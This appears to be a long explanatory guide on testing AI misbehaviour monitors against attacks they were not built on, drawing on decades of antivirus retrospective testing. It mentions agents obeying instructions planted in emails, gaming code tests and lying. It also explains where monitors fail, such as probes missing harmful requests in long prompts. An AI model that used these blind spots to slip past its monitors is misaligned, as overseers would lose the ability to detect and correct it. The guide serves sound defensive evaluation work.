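# How to test AI misbehaviour monitors against attacks they have never seen

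## What a monitor does and why testing it on known attacks misleads

An AI monitor is a program that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flags suspected misbehaviour. Companies run monitors alongside large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably enough on its own. Monitors are needed more when a model works as an agent, with software running it in a loop. At each step, the model reads the transcript, which is the record so far, then writes some text or calls a tool such as an email program, and the tool's reply is added to the transcript. The transcript can include text from the user, web pages and strangers' emails, any of which may steer the agent.

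Here, an attack is any behaviour a monitor should catch, whoever starts it. A user may ask for help breaking into a computer network. An outsider may plant instructions in an email that an AI agent will read. Or the agent may misbehave without anyone prompting it to, for instance by cheating on the tests that grade its code.

Most monitors return a suspicion score. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), the monitor rates the transcript from 1 to 10 several times at each chosen point and averages the ratings. It raises an alarm as soon as the average reaches a threshold. The company can then block the session or pass it to a human reviewer.

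### Three common kinds of monitor

The easiest monitor to build is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to judge transcripts. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, showed 22 such models a task and an AI system's solution, and asked whether the solution was misbehaviour or benign. The best model missed fewer than a tenth of the bad solutions, and the worst missed about seven in ten. The prompt is as much a part of the detector as the model is. When the instructions required the monitor to quote its evidence, it missed fewer open safety violations, but its false alarms in that category rose sharply. A prompted monitor can also read the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than reading actions and outputs alone. However, a monitor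 about as capable as the model it watches can double the running cost.

A trained text classifier is a model that has learned from many labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classify prompts and responses, and *UniGuard* (2026) compares them with AgentDoG, which classifies whole agent transcripts. Such classifiers often depend on the list of harms they learned in training. The classifiers that Pramod and colleagues tried had no category for an agent that obeys planted instructions.

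A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity rather than on its text. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, the token's activations. The simplest probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and averages the result over the whole prompt:

score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

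Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are their activations and *w* is the list of weights, which training sets so that attacks score high and benign cases score low. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), for example, uses a deception probe that reads the activations after layer 22 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and takes its threshold from the scores of 1,000 harmless samples. The watched model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports even lower error when the probe decides the clear cases and a prompted model checks the doubtful ones, which are fewer than a tenth of the total. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models.

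### Signatures and heuristics in antivirus software

Antivirus vendors faced the problem of unseen attacks decades earlier. One way they detect malware (malicious software) is by scanning files for signatures. A signature is a sequence of bytes that occurs in a known piece of malware and is unlikely to occur by chance in a clean file. Analysts obtain a sample of the malware, choose a sequence and send it to customers in an update. This method is precise, but it requires somebody to have caught the malware first.

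Heuristic detection looks for suspicious traits instead. Harley and Lee (2012), in *Heuristic Analysis*, a paper for the antivirus vendor ESET, describe a scanner that checks a file against a list of rules, adds points for each match, and flags the file if the total reaches a threshold. Rules can add points for a close resemblance to known malware or an inconsistent file header. Behaviour monitors look at what a program does when it runs, especially whether it copies itself or does damage. Either method can catch malware that nobody has catalogued, but both raise more false alarms, since many legitimate programs also do things like delete files. Harley and Lee also describe an intermediate method, the generic signature, which is a single search string that matches several known variants of a virus and sometimes a new one.

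Commercial scanners have long combined these methods, and the pressure to do so grew as malware became easier to customise. In 2013, the US standards agency NIST explained in its *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* that no tool relying mostly on signatures can keep up with attackers who can send a different file to each victim.

AI monitors contain few literal signatures, although a filter that blocks a fixed list of phrases is one. A classifier can still behave much like a signature scanner, even if its builders didn't intend it, when it has learned the wording of its training prompts. If it has instead learned what requests for stolen passwords have in common, it behaves like a heuristic scanner. A prompted monitor told to look for suspicious conduct starts out close to a heuristic scanner, but becomes more like a signature scanner as its developers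 paste past attacks into the prompt. A probe has a score and a threshold, as a heuristic scanner does, but the trait it responds to may be an accident of its training data.

This makes AI monitors harder to judge by inspection. An antivirus vendor can look up which viruses its signature database covers, but a classifier's weights contain no such list. Testing the classifier on attacks that were not in its training data is the practical way to find out whether it has learned wordings or traits.

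### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester runs a monitor on 1,000 attacks and 5,000 benign cases, which are transcripts without misbehaviour. The monitor's builders had access to 900 of the attacks while they worked on it. The other 100 are new to the monitor.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the monitor was built on | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| New attacks | 30 | 70 | 100 |
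| Benign cases | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

Two rates summarise such a table:

miss rate = attacks not flagged ÷ all attacks = 70 ÷ 1,000 = 7%

false alarm rate = benign cases flagged ÷ all benign cases = 50 ÷ 5,000 = 1%

The detection rate is one minus the miss rate, here 93%. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent transcripts, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues found that, across their 22 models, fewer misses tended to go with more false alarms (a moderate correlation of −0.54).

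Researchers often want one number that does not hang on a threshold, and the usual choice is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from its strictest setting to its loosest. The area beneath it has a simple meaning. Pick one attack and one benign case at random; the AUROC is the probability that the attack gets the higher score, with ties counting half:

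AUROC = P(attack score > benign score) + ½ P(attack score = benign score)

A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The measure's weakness is that it counts performance at thresholds no company could accept, because they would flag a large part of ordinary traffic. Pramod and colleagues therefore also report the detection rate with false alarms held below 10%.

### Why 93% can mean 30%

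The monitor in the table detects 93% of the attacks. It catches all 900 attacks its builders already had and 30% of the others. The perfect score on the 900 is weak evidence of the monitor's ability, since the builders could keep adjusting it until it caught them all. Only the 30% figure is relevant to attacks nobody has seen yet.

The overall score is a weighted average:

overall detection = (share of known attacks × detection of known) + (share of new attacks × detection of new)

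With the numbers above, the monitor's overall score is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 30% = 93%. The weights are the shares of known and new attacks that the tester put in the test set. With equal numbers of each, the same monitor would have scored 65%; with 99 known attacks for each new one, it would have scored 99.3%. Known attacks do recur, so catching them is useful. But 93% is a good estimate of the monitor's performance in use only if nine in ten future attacks repeat old ones, and a test set provides no evidence that they will.

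The average can also rank monitors in the wrong order. A second monitor that catches 850 of the 900 known attacks and 70 of the 100 new ones scores 92%, one point below the first, although it catches more than twice as many new attacks. AUROC has the same problem because it also averages over attacks. A monitor that ranks known attacks perfectly (1.0) and new ones at random (0.5) gets 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which most readers would take for an excellent result.

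Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten real classifiers on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were new and the rest came from public collections. The top scorer, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 85.3% of all prompts, 91.0% of the public ones and 33.8% of the new ones. As in the invented example, the new cases made up only a tenth of the test, so they lowered the overall score only slightly. These are accuracies on a mixture of harmful and benign prompts, not detection rates, and the exact figures should be treated with some caution because the paper's breakdown by source adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. The new prompts were also written to be subtle, so part of the fall probably reflects difficulty rather than novelty. Young suggests, but does not show, that the public prompts were in the classifiers' training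 data.

Yang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of training, because they measured a monitor before and after training it. Training a small model on examples of insecure code and similar violations cut its miss rate on that kind of misbehaviour from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false alarm rate of 0.03. Testing only on that kind would not have shown that the trained monitor's miss rate rose to 0.86 on specification gaming in code, where a system satisfies the letter of a task but defeats its purpose.

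An attack can be new to a monitor even if it is of a familiar kind. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones that contained requests for help with cyberattacks. The simple averaging probe missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones, as expected, because averaging over a very long text dilutes the signal from a brief harmful passage. A redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 9% of the short attacks and 3% of the long ones.

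A large drop is not inevitable. One of Young's ten classifiers, from IBM, lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier that held up on most risk topics excluded from its training, though its accuracy fell to 62.2% on copyright violations. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), trained on an unusually varied collection of falsehoods, worked well on tasks unlike their training, including one on which earlier researchers had found probes ineffective. Because the gaps range from a few points to nearly the whole score, no standard discount would turn a score of 93% into an accurate forecast, so testers have to measure the monitor on new attacks.

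### How far the comparison with antivirus goes

Antivirus testers have long tried to do this, and much of their experience carries over. The malware they test against also keeps changing. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) ran older versions of antivirus products on later malware to check whether they could detect threats in advance, and gave the daily arrival of new malware as the reason. Reliable labels take a lot of work in both fields. Harley and Lee complain of testers whose "viruses" turned out to be broken or legitimate files, and Yang and colleagues had two experts review each candidate case of specification gaming and kept it only if both agreed. False alarms also do harm in both fields. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses when they chose thresholds.

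The comparison with antivirus testing is weakest on the supply of new attacks. AV-TEST's *Malware* page reports over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, and Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports half a million malicious files a day for 2025. An antivirus tester can collect new attacks by waiting a few weeks. Serious misbehaviour by AI systems is rare in ordinary use, so researchers mostly have to produce it. Pramod and colleagues had a language model write the agent's side of their transcripts and simulate the replies from the agent's tools. They warn that benchmark results probably overstate real safety, since real attackers can always be more inventive than the people who build the test.

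AI misbehaviour is also harder to define than malware. A tester can check that a file is a virus by running it and seeing whether it replicates, but no such check can distinguish an AI system that games its task from one that is merely bad at it. Antivirus researchers face a version of this problem, because a program that records keystrokes may be spyware or a tool its user agreed to, and the code can be identical. But they also have plenty of clear cases, whereas disputed cases are among the main things a test of an AI monitor is supposed to measure.

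A tester who wants the 30% rather than the 93% therefore has to settle several things before running any transcripts. They must set a date after which nobody may change the monitor, and say whether its prompt, threshold and later updates count as part of it. They need attacks that weren't used to build or tune it, a record of where each one came from, and a rule for how different a new attack must be from the old ones. Someone has to decide the disputed labels, preferably without knowing the monitor's output. The tester also has to choose which benign cases to include, how many false alarms to tolerate, and how many attacks to run so that the result is unlikely to be luck. Someone who also sells the monitor will see all of these choices differently.

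## Freezing the detector and testing it on later attacks

The surest way to prevent a detector's developers from seeing the test attacks is to use attacks that nobody had seen when the developers stopped work on it. Antivirus testers have done this since the early 2000s. They freeze a product on a certain date, wait for new malware to appear, and run the frozen version on it. They call this a retrospective test, though "frozen test" is a plainer name.

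In an example from ESET's *How Do You Test Anti-Virus For Unknown Virus Detection?* (2006), a tester stops updating a scanner on 30 April, collects malware discovered between 1 May and 31 July, and scans the collection with the April version. Any file the scanner catches is detected without a signature written for that particular file. Harley and Lee mention three months as a common gap.

### How the test works

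The tester installs the product with its latest update and saves a copy of the machine. After that, the product must not receive any new information, so the tester has to block queries to the vendor's servers as well as updates. Many scanners send these queries when they find an unfamiliar file. The server's list of known malware may have been updated minutes earlier, so a single query could give the product information from after the freeze. AV-Comparatives ran its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) offline because vendors might have blacklisted most of the samples by the time the lab finished its work.

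The tester then gathers malware that appeared after the freeze. The relevant date is when anyone first saw a file, which can be well before the tester received it. Testers can look up when each file was first submitted to services such as VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many scanners.

Next, the tester runs each file on an unprotected machine to confirm that it does harm. Harley and Lee stress that this step is still necessary when the scanner is frozen. The tester scans the collection with the old, frozen product only after this check. Many testers also run the files that the scan missed, to see whether the product's behaviour monitor stops them. The tester also puts clean files through the same product to measure its false alarms.

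To test a detector on unseen attacks, the detector must be frozen before the attacks are collected. *VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) describes how Virus Bulletin, a British security magazine that also certifies scanners, used to do the reverse. It closed its malware collection a few days before vendors had to submit their products, so that all vendors had time to cover the samples. That is a useful test of whether vendors keep up with known malware, but it doesn't measure how well their products detect new malware.

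Balzarotti, in *A short history of Malware Research*, links the idea of testing on future malware to Andreas Marx of the testing lab AV-TEST, who presented the paper *Retrospective testing – how good heuristics really work* at the Virus Bulletin conference in 2002. But according to ESET, Igor Muttik of the antivirus vendor McAfee presented a paper on retrospective testing at the same conference a year earlier, and it inspired Andreas Clementi of AV-Comparatives to run such tests. An anniversary article carried by MacSurfer dates AV-Comparatives' first retrospective tests to 2004. Part of the appeal was ethical, because testers didn't have to write new viruses to find out how a scanner would cope with them.

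### The AV-Comparatives series

AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) froze 18 antivirus products on 1 March 2012 and tested them on one sample each of 4,138 new malware variants that appeared around 2 March. On scanning alone, the products caught between 47% and 95% of the samples. Qihoo caught 95%, but the lab rated its false alarms as "very many".

Eleven vendors had also asked the lab to run the samples that their scanners missed. This raised PC Tools' score from 53% to 82% and Kaspersky's from 90% to 97%, but behaviour monitoring added little in at least half of the products.

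The later tests had fewer samples and a similar spread of scores:

| Freeze date | Products | New samples | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2012 | 18 | 4,138 | 47% | 97% |
| 7 March 2014 | 13 | 1,200 | 57% | 98% |
| 3 March 2015 | 12 | 1,463 | 47% | 99% |

These scores look high for a test on unseen malware, partly because the gap is short. By 2012 vendors were releasing updates so often that new malware stayed unknown for much less time than before. AV-Comparatives therefore cut its collection period to about a day, and noted that scores rose as a result. A product that catches 90% of tomorrow's malware may do much worse on malware from three months ahead, so a score from a frozen test means little unless the length of the gap is reported with it.

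The scores also depend on how the tester counts a warning that leaves the decision to the user. AV-Comparatives gave these warnings half credit. In the lab's 2015 test, Emsisoft's product blocked 777 of the 1,463 samples, asked the user about 667 and let 19 through, for a score of 76%. The score would have been 99% with full credit for the warnings and 53% with no credit. Testers face the same choice with an AI monitor that sends doubtful sessions to a human reviewer, and they should make it before they see the results.

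The vendors could also dispute the choice of samples. In 2014 AV-Comparatives used only one sample per variant, partly so that vendors could check the results in reasonable time. In 2015 the lab chose samples by how widespread they were. Fabian Wosar, a developer at Emsisoft, complained in the forum thread *AV-Comparatives* (FleischmannTV, 2015) that 14 of his product's 19 misses were essentially one piece of malware, slightly repacked.

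The series ended with the 2015 test, the last entry in the lab's own list, AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*. AV-Comparatives' *Summary Report 2016* (2016) covers that year's main tests but does not include a heuristic test or explain its absence. AV-Comparatives' *Archive of AV-C Tests/Reviews 2004-2024* comes closest to giving an official reason. There the lab says that, in general, its discontinued tests are of less interest today or are partly covered by other tests. As an example, it says heuristic detection now plays a role in its Real-World Protection Test, which tests products with their updates and internet connection.

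Low participation may have contributed, since the test was optional and went ahead only if enough vendors joined. One commenter in FleischmannTV's thread counted 18 products in 2012, 17 in 2013, 13 in 2014 and 12 in 2015. Another, who posts as IBK and appears to speak for AV-Comparatives, replied that there had been only 12 in 2011 as well. IBK said some vendors without strong behaviour monitoring stayed out after the lab added that component, because most vendors dislike tests in which they may score low. If that's right, the published scores are somewhat higher than the whole industry would have earned, since the weakest products were the most likely to be missing. The work involved can't have helped either, since the lab needed several months after a March freeze to produce a report.

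### Virus Bulletin's comparison of before and after

A detector may score low in a frozen test because the attacks were new, or because they were hard to detect for some other reason, as Young's subtle prompts probably were.

Virus Bulletin found a partial solution in 2009 with its RAP ("reactive and proactive") test. As Hawes explains, the magazine sorted malware by the week it first appeared. Three sets came from the three weeks before the deadline for submitting products, and a fourth came from the week after. All four came through the same channels, mostly the daily collections that antivirus labs share. If a product does well on malware from the week before the deadline and badly on malware from the week after, the most likely explanation is that the later malware was new, because little else should have changed in two weeks.

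Hawes expected detection to be best on the oldest samples, to fall slightly over the next two weeks, and to drop sharply after the deadline. Trial results broadly matched this, but many products did surprisingly badly on the oldest samples. He warned that factors such as sample selection and even national holidays could distort a single round, and asked readers to wait for patterns over several rounds.

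By August 2016 the test used five-day periods, two on each side of the deadline. Virus Bulletin (2016) published results that include these three products, with detection in per cent:

| Product | Days −10 to −6 | Days −5 to −1 | Days +1 to +5 | Days +6 to +10 | Overall RAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avast Business Security | 95.35 | 93.01 | 71.81 | 62.90 | 85.23 |
| AVG Internet Security | 94.18 | 94.53 | 65.70 | 55.80 | 83.15 |
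| Zillya! Internet Security | 54.07 | 46.80 | 36.20 | 31.78 | 44.95 |

Avast's detection fell by 21 points at the deadline and AVG's by 29, although the two had been almost level on older malware. Both then lost roughly another 9 or 10 points within five days, a decline steep enough that AV-Comparatives' one-day gap seems a fairly mild test. Zillya! was already missing about half of the malware from before the deadline, so novelty explains only part of its poor detection.

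The overall score hides most of this. The published figures fit a formula that gives the older samples twice the weight of the newer ones. For Avast, whose averages before and after the deadline were 94.18% and 67.35%:

(2 × 94.18 + 67.35) ÷ 3 = 85.24

A buyer who reads only the last column of the table would think Avast catches about 85% of malware, which was not true in either period. The same averaging turned 30% into 93% in the AI monitor example, but Virus Bulletin also published the figures for each period.

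### Did a scanner from 2015 see two years ahead?

The British testing company SE Labs tried a much longer gap in its *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018). It took a May 2015 version of CylancePROTECT, a scanner that relies on a machine-learning model, and ran it offline on nine threats that appeared later, with five variants of each. One was WannaCry, ransomware from 2017 that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The old scanner stopped 43 of the 45 variants. The time between the model's creation and the first sighting of a threat, which SE Labs called the "predictive advantage", averaged 25 months.

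SE Labs ran parts of the test carefully. It confirmed the model's age from the timestamp on its digital signature, checked that every threat worked on an unprotected machine, and did not share its samples with Cylance until the test was over. It also ran the same attacks on three later versions of the model, with similar results. This is fair evidence that a classifier trained in 2015 could recognise some of the ransomware of 2017.

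The 25-month figure, however, is the average age gap between the model and the samples that SE Labs picked. SE Labs lists a number of months for each of the 45 variants, and the mean of all 45 is 25.3. The two variants that got past the scanner therefore seem to count towards its advantage like the rest, though removing any two variants would change the mean by less than a month. If SE Labs had picked only samples from 2016, a scanner that stopped all of them could not have scored above 19 months. No model from May 2015 could have reached 35 months, because the test ended in March 2018.

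It isn't clear what the dates refer to. SE Labs describes Petya, one of the nine threats, as an attack from early 2016, less than a year after the model was created. Yet it credits the scanner with a lead of 25 to 29 months on Petya's variants. Perhaps each variant has its own first-seen date, but then the scanner's average comes mostly from recognising late versions of older threats.

SE Labs' accounts also differ on where the variants came from. In its *Predictive malware response testing methodology* (2018), SE Labs planned to take one real file for each threat and make four altered versions of it in the lab. In the published results, it describes all five as found in the wild. If the lab did make the four altered versions, it's hard to say what a first-seen date would mean for them.

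Five variants of WannaCry are not five independent tests of a scanner, so the evidence is closer to nine results than to 45. SE Labs also chose all nine threats for their impact and publicity. A scanner might do better or worse on the thousands of threats that never made the news, and nobody can tell which from this test. SE Labs tested no other vendor's 2015 scanner, so we can't judge whether 43 out of 45 was unusual.

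Cylance paid for the test and chose the models. It did not get SE Labs' samples in advance, but by 2018 it could easily have obtained copies of WannaCry and checked which of its old models stopped it before choosing. There's no evidence that it did, and the similar results from the later models make the choice matter less. A few months before the test, Harley (2017) had warned in *The (testing) world turned upside down*, written for Cylance's competitor ESET, that commissioned tests tend to follow the client's wishes and that the client may have the final decision on what is published. SE Labs states that it published every result for this model.

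To check for false alarms, SE Labs downloaded 50 popular applications and visited 50 popular websites. Cylance's scanner quarantined one of the applications, a tool for viewing spreadsheets. SE Labs then found that the tool came with potentially unwanted code, and reported no false alarms. Leaving the tool out is defensible, because the methodology had excluded programs of that kind from the start, but SE Labs made the decision after seeing the result. Counting the tool would have given a false alarm rate of 1 in 50, or 2%. The websites add little evidence, because this was a test of a file scanner. Even with no false alarms on 50 programs, the true rate could be several per cent.

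AV-Comparatives and Virus Bulletin avoided much of this trouble by freezing current products and then waiting for new attacks. Because the attacks did not exist yet, nobody could pick the version that happened to do well on them. Testing an old version is quicker and allows a gap of years between the product and the attacks. The tester should then choose the version by a rule set in advance, such as the last release before a given date, and take the attacks from a complete list rather than from news coverage.

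### What to freeze in an AI monitor

An antivirus product usually comes as one package, so the tester can save all of it. Even in antivirus products, the parts around the detection engine matter a great deal. One commenter in FleischmannTV's thread pointed out that Lavasoft's free scanner used an engine licensed from Bitdefender but lacked Bitdefender's behaviour monitor. In the 2015 test, Bitdefender's own product scored 99% and Lavasoft's scored 53%.

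AI monitors often have several parts. A developer may take another company's language model, write a prompt for it, add a few examples and put a filter in front. Changing any of these can change the detector, so a note that "the model" stayed the same isn't enough to show that the detector was frozen.

| Part | How a change could spoil the test | How to fix it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training can turn new attacks into known ones | Store the file, with a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) |
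| Prompt | One added sentence can describe a trick from last week | Save the exact text, including any list of harms |
| Examples | A database of past attacks may grow every day | Save a copy and block additions |
| Threshold | Lowering it catches attacks that the monitor had missed | Record the number before the new attacks arrive |
| Filters | A list of banned phrases can catch an attack before the model reads it | Save the lists and the code, including any rule that shortens long transcripts |
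| Hosted model | The provider can put a new model behind an old name | Request a dated version and record it with each result |

It is easy to forget to freeze the threshold, because researchers who report AUROC don't need one. Others choose it after the test, so that the monitor flags, say, 1% of the benign cases. This helps when comparing two monitors, but it gives each a threshold that its developer could not have known on the freeze date. Suppose a developer sets the threshold in January to flag 1% of ordinary traffic. By April users have taken up new kinds of work, and the same threshold flags 3%. The tester should report the 3%, because a company running the monitor would have seen that rate. The test therefore needs benign cases from after the freeze as well as attacks.

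Hosted models are the hardest to freeze in practice because the developer doesn't hold the weights and so can't store them. Providers often offer a dated version alongside a general name that always points to the newest model, and a frozen test needs the dated version. But providers sometimes retire old versions before the tester has finished, and they may add their own filters in front of the model without changing its name.

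A tester can at least watch for such changes. On the freeze date, they run a few hundred fixed transcripts through the monitor and keep the scores, then run the same transcripts again on the day of the test. Language models often give slightly different answers to the same input, so the scores needn't match exactly, but a shift larger than the usual variation means that something has changed. The tester should also freeze the settings that control randomness and the number of ratings that the monitor averages, since both affect how much the scores vary. If the monitor can search the web, the tester has to switch that off or restrict it to pages from before the freeze, because a search can give the monitor newer information, just as a query to the vendor's server can for a virus scanner.

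Unlike an antivirus product, a probe is tied to one model, because its weights only make sense for the model it was trained on. If the company replaces its agent with a newer one during the test, the old probe won't work on the new agent's activations. The tester can instead run the new agent's transcripts through the old model and apply the probe there. That seems reasonable when the attack is a stranger planting instructions in an email, since the old model processes the same email. It is more doubtful when the attack is a lie told by the new agent, because the old model only processes the text of the lie, and its activations may look quite different from those of a model that is lying.

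Freezing also rules out a common shortcut, in which researchers shuffle a collection of attacks, train on most of it and test on the rest. Some training attacks will then be newer than some test attacks, so the detector learns from information that wouldn't have been available when those test attacks appeared. Malware researchers made this mistake for years, and Balzarotti says most of the earlier machine-learning experiments "were wrong and biased". His slides list later work on "temporal sample consistency", which means that every training sample must be older than every test sample. They also mention a similar rule for labels, under which a detector supposedly trained in January should use the labels people had in January, without corrections from June.

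### The cut-off date of the underlying model

One freeze date is enough for a virus scanner, which contains only what its vendor put into it, but a monitor built on a language model also has a training cut-off, the date when the model's training text ends. That text, much of it from the web, may include papers about attacks on AI systems, forum posts with working examples, and whole public test sets, which the monitor's developer may never have seen. When material from the test was in the training data, testers call it contamination.

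Here is how it can happen, with invented dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | A researcher posts attack A on a public website, with a full transcript |
| 30 June 2025 | Training cut-off of a language model, M |
| 12 September 2025 | Another researcher posts attack B |
| 1 November 2025 | The provider releases M |
| 10 January 2026 | A developer starts to build a monitor on M, without having seen A or B |
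| 1 February 2026 | The developer freezes the monitor |
| 20 February 2026 | The tester comes across A and B for the first time, in a company's records |
| 5 March 2026 | Attack C appears for the first time anywhere |

If the tester goes by the date they discovered each attack, all three count as later than the freeze. But A was public before M's training cut-off, so although it is new to the developer, the monitor may catch it only because M learned from the posted transcript. B appeared too late to be in M's training data, but it was public for months before the freeze, and the tester has only the developer's word that nobody used it. Only C is certainly new to both the developer and M.

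A safe test therefore needs the dates in this order:

training cut-off of every model in the monitor < freeze date < first appearance of the attack anywhere

The left half holds automatically as long as nobody changes the model, since a model can't learn from text that appeared after its release. It can fail if somebody replaces the model later. Suppose that in June 2026 the provider replaces M with a successor whose training data run to the end of April. Attack C may now be in the monitor's training data, even though the developer has not changed the prompt or the threshold. Reusing a public test set creates the same problem, because a set that was new to every monitor in 2025 may be in the training data of the models that monitors use in 2026.

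The release date of the exact model version is a safer limit than the cut-off date the provider announces. Companies usually train a model in several stages, and the later stages can include more recent material. They also look for attacks on their own models and train on what they find, without publishing it. Some train on their users' conversations, so a tester who runs a private test set through a hosted model may be giving the company that test set to train its next model on.

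It's hard to say how much contamination inflates a score, because a model may have seen a description of an attack once in training, among billions of other pages, and still fail to recognise it in a transcript. The monitor can legitimately use knowledge from the web, since it will also have that knowledge in deployment, where it will help against published attacks. But a detection that relies on this knowledge isn't evidence that the monitor would catch an attack nobody has published.

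The Virus Bulletin design suggests a way to estimate the effect. The tester takes only attacks that the developer never had and sorts them by the date they first became public. If the monitor catches 85% of those from the months before the model's training cut-off and 60% of those from the months after, contamination is a plausible cause. A steady decline over the whole period would instead suggest that attackers are getting better. Contamination may not produce a sharp drop at the cut-off, because people keep writing about an attack long after it appears, and the last months before a cut-off tend to be thinly covered in the training data. The attacks from before and after the cut-off also have to be of similar kinds.

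All of this requires more attacks than most AI testers have. Collecting even a few dozen real attacks may take months, and by then the provider may have retired the hosted model that the monitor ran on.

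## Testing the whole system with its updates

Antivirus vendors' main objection to frozen tests is that nobody uses a frozen scanner. Customers run a product that downloads frequent updates, checks unfamiliar files with the vendor's servers, and has several layers, so a web filter may block a malicious page before any file reaches the scanner. A frozen test disables most of this. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is an industry body whose members include vendors and testers. According to AMTSO's *Whole-Product Testing Guidelines* (2016), a product with cloud look-ups may miss the first few sightings of a threat and block all the later ones. A tester who measures detection only once won't see this change.

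O'Donnell (2007), in *Real-world testing of email anti-virus solutions*, added that heuristics mostly catch small changes to old viruses. He argued that the viruses that become serious threats tend to be radically different, so the vendor's reaction speed matters more. This conclusion suited his employer, Cloudmark, which sold a service that reacted to new email threats within minutes. But he mainly criticised running an up-to-date scanner on an old collection of viruses, which makes the scanner look better than it is. His two remedies were to test on live traffic, or to roll the product back to its state when each virus first appeared, which is close to a frozen test.

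Frozen tests are useful because they isolate one ability. AMTSO notes that in any test with everything else switched off, the tester needn't guess which part of the product stopped the attack. A scanner with a frozen score of 60% recognises 60% of new malware without help, but another layer or a later update might stop some of the other 40% from infecting a customer. AMTSO still recommends testing the whole product, because the parts often work together in ways that separate tests can't show.

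### Running a live attack

In a whole-product test, the tester sets up a computer as a customer would, usually with default settings, and leaves the updates and internet connection on. The tester delivers the attack by its usual route, so malware that spreads by email comes in an email. The tester lets it run, and the product may intervene at any point. Afterwards the tester compares the machine with its earlier state, using their own tools because the product's log may be incomplete or wrong. They then restore the machine and start the next attack. The false alarm test uses the same settings.

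The tester has to define success beforehand. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) lists four possible measures:

- detection: whether the product reported anything
- removal: whether any files or changed settings remain
- persistence: whether the malware is still running or will start again after a reboot
- damage: whether the malware achieved its purpose, for instance by sending out private data.

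A product that deletes a password stealer just after the stealer has sent off the passwords succeeds on the first three measures and fails on the fourth. The same can happen with an AI monitor that flags an agent an hour after the agent has emailed out a customer database.

This realism makes the test hard to repeat. The product changes from day to day, and so does the malware's environment. Some malware does nothing if it can't reach a particular server, and a malicious website may stop sending its code after several requests. Two products tested an hour apart may therefore face different attacks. AMTSO suggests keeping detailed logs of what the malware did and repeating the test with new samples, for example every day for a month. A tester can also record an attack and replay it, though the product must keep its normal internet connection.

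Live testing is also more work than testing on a fixed collection, where a tester checks each label once and reuses it in every later test. O'Donnell points out that on live email, someone has to examine every message, whether the filter blocks it or lets it through.

The tester also can no longer prove that an attack was new to the product. If the product blocks a file that the vendor added to its servers an hour earlier, the block protects the customer but doesn't show that the product can recognise an unseen attack. The test can even cause the detection, because a query about a rare file may alert the vendor.

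A tester with enough machines can run a frozen copy of the product and the live version side by side on the same attacks. If the frozen copy stops 55 of 100 attacks and the live version stops 85, then updates, look-ups and the other layers together account for the extra 30. The tester may be able to tell from the logs which of these stopped the extra attacks.

### How long users are exposed

When a product can update during the test, the result also depends on how quickly it responds to new attacks. The basic measure is response time, which runs from the first sighting of an attack until the product detects it. Users may be exposed for longer than this, because the update still has to reach their computers.

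Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, in *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (2020), proposed six metrics for antivirus products. Four of them concern detection over time:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Initial detection rate | Share of samples detected on the day the researchers collected them |
| Final detection rate | Share detected after 30 days |
| Attack opportunity window | Time the product takes to start detecting new samples |
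| Detection regression | Whether the product later stops detecting a sample |

The other two metrics concern the names that products give to malware, since a vague name doesn't help anyone clean up an infection. The researchers scored three leading products on all six metrics, and each was best for a different kind of user.

To see how detection changes over time, they submitted new Windows malware to VirusTotal every day for 30 days. On the first day, fewer than half of the samples were detected by any of the site's many scanners. For the worldwide samples, the share rose to 55% within four days, then to only about 65% by day 23, and reached 100% on day 29.

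The curve reaches 100% because the researchers included only malware that at least one scanner detected on day 30. They left out any malware that every scanner still missed. The curve also overstates the protection a customer gets from one product, because it counts a sample as detected when any scanner catches it. The scanner versions on VirusTotal can differ from those on customers' machines, although the researchers ran some products locally as a check. The slow rise is still useful evidence that testing on a single day leaves out much of the scanners' performance.

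It's better to include undetected attacks when calculating response time. Suppose a tester follows ten new attacks for 30 days. The product catches four immediately, three after two days and one after ten days, but misses the last two. The average response time for the eight it caught is two days. If the tester counts the other two as 30 days each, the average is 7.6 days, and even that is too low, because the product still hadn't caught them when the test ended. The median is two days however long those two take. The tester can report the median and the 20% of attacks still undetected after 30 days.

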